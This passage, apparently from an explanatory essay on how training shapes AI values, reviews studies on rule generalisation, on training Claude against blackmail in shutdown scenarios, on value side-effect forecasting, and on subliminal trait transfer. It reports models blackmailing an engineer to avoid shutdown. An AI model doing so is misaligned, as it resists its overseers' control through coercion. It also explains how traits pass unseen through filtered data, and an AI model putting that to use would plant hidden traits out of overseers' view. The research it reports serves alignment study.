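A developer can't demonstrate every rule she cares about. Baines and colleagues therefore trained models on examples that always followed the charter but needed only five of its seven clauses. The documents covered all seven. Every model learned the five demonstrated clauses perfectly, even without the documents. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the other two 53 per cent of the time with the documents and 19 per cent without. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, followed them 37 per cent of the time with the documents and 26 per cent without.

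The documents helped less when they only described the two clauses, without worked cases. In another experiment, with an invented programming language, models used the undemonstrated rules even less after supervised training on examples of the other rules. When code never uses a construction, the language may not have it or nobody may have needed it yet, so the examples may have been evidence against the undemonstrated rules.

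### Examples that include reasons

A teacher can also put more into the examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in tests of agentic misalignment. In one test, the model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him over an affair.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant never took the unethical option. The average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, such as to think carefully and respect rules and oversight, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers, the assistant still declined the unethical option but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best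 of these sets brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

The action alone fits many rules. An assistant that doesn't blackmail anybody may object to blackmail, or it may have been too busy with its assigned task to consider it. A stated reason rules out the second explanation. These sets of examples therefore had different consistent sets, so the gain doesn't show that the model interpreted identical examples differently. The new answers may also have been better in other ways, although Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they made the sets equally large.

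Success on these tests could have come from the wrong rule, such as "behave well when the situation looks like this test". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved the test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model also did better in a broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time, hardly better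 than with no training.

They also trained a model on texts about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs. This lowered the rate at which it blackmailed the engineer from 65 per cent to 19 per cent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, two versions of a model received the same ordinary training, but only one was also trained on the documents. The advantage from the documents persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

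OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports mostly negative results. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and added a control that the comparison of blackmail rates lacked. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the ethical action, a second on the same number about AIs that choose the unethical one, and a third on neither set. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

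On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy that had read about good AIs and the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy that had read about neither. On one benchmark, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. When the models acted on their own, for example by working on impossible coding tasks, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

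OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make a model more aware of ethical questions. Anthropic's comparison with a model that read no documents can't rule this out. Anthropic also followed the documents with rewards for harmless behaviour, which supported the same values, while OpenAI's later training had little to do with values. This may explain why the effect lasted in Anthropic's study and faded in OpenAI's, but neither group tested this. Opposing documents did lead to opposing rules in the experiment with trading voyages, but those documents described the task that the model later performed.

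### Forecasting side effects from inside the model

Training a model on one value can also change how it handles others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how well a developer could forecast these side effects before paying for the training.

To find out what there was to predict, they trained four base models on one value at a time. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and used two training methods. They then tested each trained model on up to 66 values in situations where two values recommend different actions. Suppose a model acts on some value $v$ in a share $a$ of these situations before training and in a share $a'$ afterwards. The side effect is

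$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}\ \text{ if } a'\ge a, \qquad G=\frac{a'-a}{a}\ \text{ if } a'<a.$$

If training on empathy raises a model's honesty score from 0.6 to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap between the original score and 1, so $G = 0.25$. If it lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.45, the model loses a quarter of its original score, so $G = -0.25$.

To make a forecast, Liu and colleagues compared how the untrained model represents different values. For each value, they used pairs of answers to the same question, one in line with the value and one opposed to it. As the model processes an answer, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The average activations for supporting answers, minus those for opposing answers, form a *persona vector* for the value. If two values' vectors point in similar directions, training on one value should strengthen the other.

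The best methods based on activations had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured side effects. A standard text-similarity program reached only 0.05 when it compared written descriptions of the values, and did better with example answers, though not as well as the activations. Similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect empathy differently than training on empathy affects honesty, so the highest correlation any similarity measure could reach was about 0.89.

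A correlation of 0.45 makes the forecast useful but far from reliable. If both quantities were jointly normal, the forecast would correctly rank two randomly chosen side effects by size about 65 per cent of the time. Forecasts from written descriptions would do so about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Developers typically set out the values they want in written documents, but they can learn almost nothing from reading them about which values will strengthen or weaken one another in training.

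The vectors also helped to predict how firmly a model would hold its values. Liu and colleagues trained a model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation that made it look as if the model had just acted against its values. Models whose six values had similar persona vectors were more likely to return to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions did not significantly predict whether a model would return.

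The teacher needs access to a model's internals to use the method, but perhaps not to those of the model she is training. The pattern of similarities among the values was much the same in all the models tested, with an average correlation of 0.84. She might therefore be able to measure an open model and apply the results to another, though the tests covered only two model families.

The forecast starts from a value that the examples are known to teach, so the driver can't use it to find out whether her model will learn to avoid schools or to seek out views. Liu and colleagues mention work closer to what she needs, in which Sun and colleagues try to predict how a particular training set will change a model's values.

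### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, a teacher could at least read the examples and list some of the rules they fit. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect, *subliminal learning*, for which reading the examples isn't enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. A source model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter discards everything except correctly formatted three-digit numbers. A second model, the student, trains on these numbers without seeing the instruction. When somebody asks the student for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than before. (The papers call the source model a teacher, but it doesn't choose its numbers to convey anything.)

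A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Suppose the number it writes is $a+b$ and its fondness for cats is $a$. The source model and the student both start with both weights at 0. The source model ends up with $a=1$ and $b=0$, so it writes 1 and is fond of cats. The student is then trained to write 1 by gradient descent in small steps. The two weights contribute equally to the number, so each step changes them equally, and the student ends at $a=b=\tfrac12$. It is now half as fond of cats as the source model, although it was trained only on a number unrelated to cats.

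The weights $a=0$ and $b=1$ would have fitted the lesson just as well, without any fondness for cats. Every point on a line of possible weights fits the example, and the learning algorithm picks the one nearest to the starting weights. If the student's fondness for cats depended on a third weight, the lesson wouldn't change it.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. Let the source model differ from the common starting model by a small change of weights $\Delta$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the answers to the training prompts respond to changes in the weights. If the student reduces its squared error on the source model's answers, its first small step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Its component in the direction of $\Delta$ has the sign of

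$$\Delta\cdot J^\top J\,\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the source model, whatever the prompts are about. A student with a different starting model has a different $J$, so the guarantee fails. Cloud and colleagues reported no transmission between models with different origins, which is consistent with this. But the result doesn't determine how much of a trait the student picks up, and it assumes that the source model's weights have changed. In the cat experiment only the instruction differs, so the argument applies only if the instruction works like a small change of weights.

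Nief and colleagues found that transmission is fragile even when the student starts from the same model. They trained students with *LoRA*, a common method that freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the correction can be. A fondness for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, but one for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, probably because a limited correction has to reuse the same directions for numbers and animals, as the miniature model does, while full training can match the numbers in other ways.

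The effect also depended on the system prompt, which, for example, identifies the model as Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often a Qwen student trained at rank 32, whose source model strongly favored wolves, mentioned wolves when asked about animals.

| Instruction during training | Test: "You are Qwen" | Test: no instruction | Test: "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
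| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That may be too strong, because Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures transfer among 30 traits and finds that related traits transfer together, in groupings that recur across models. It also cites work in which a trait was transferred through the selection of data.

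A teacher who inspects only the content of her data can't detect any of this, because only numbers remain after filtering. She would have to know which model wrote the data and whether her student shares its origin. If she has access to both models, she can look for the places where they would have continued a sequence differently. Nief and colleagues report that an earlier study removed the effect by leaving those places out of the training. She can also test the student afterwards, but she has to use the instruction it was trained with. For the first student in the table, wolves appear in 13 per cent of answers without any instruction, but in half of them with the training instruction.
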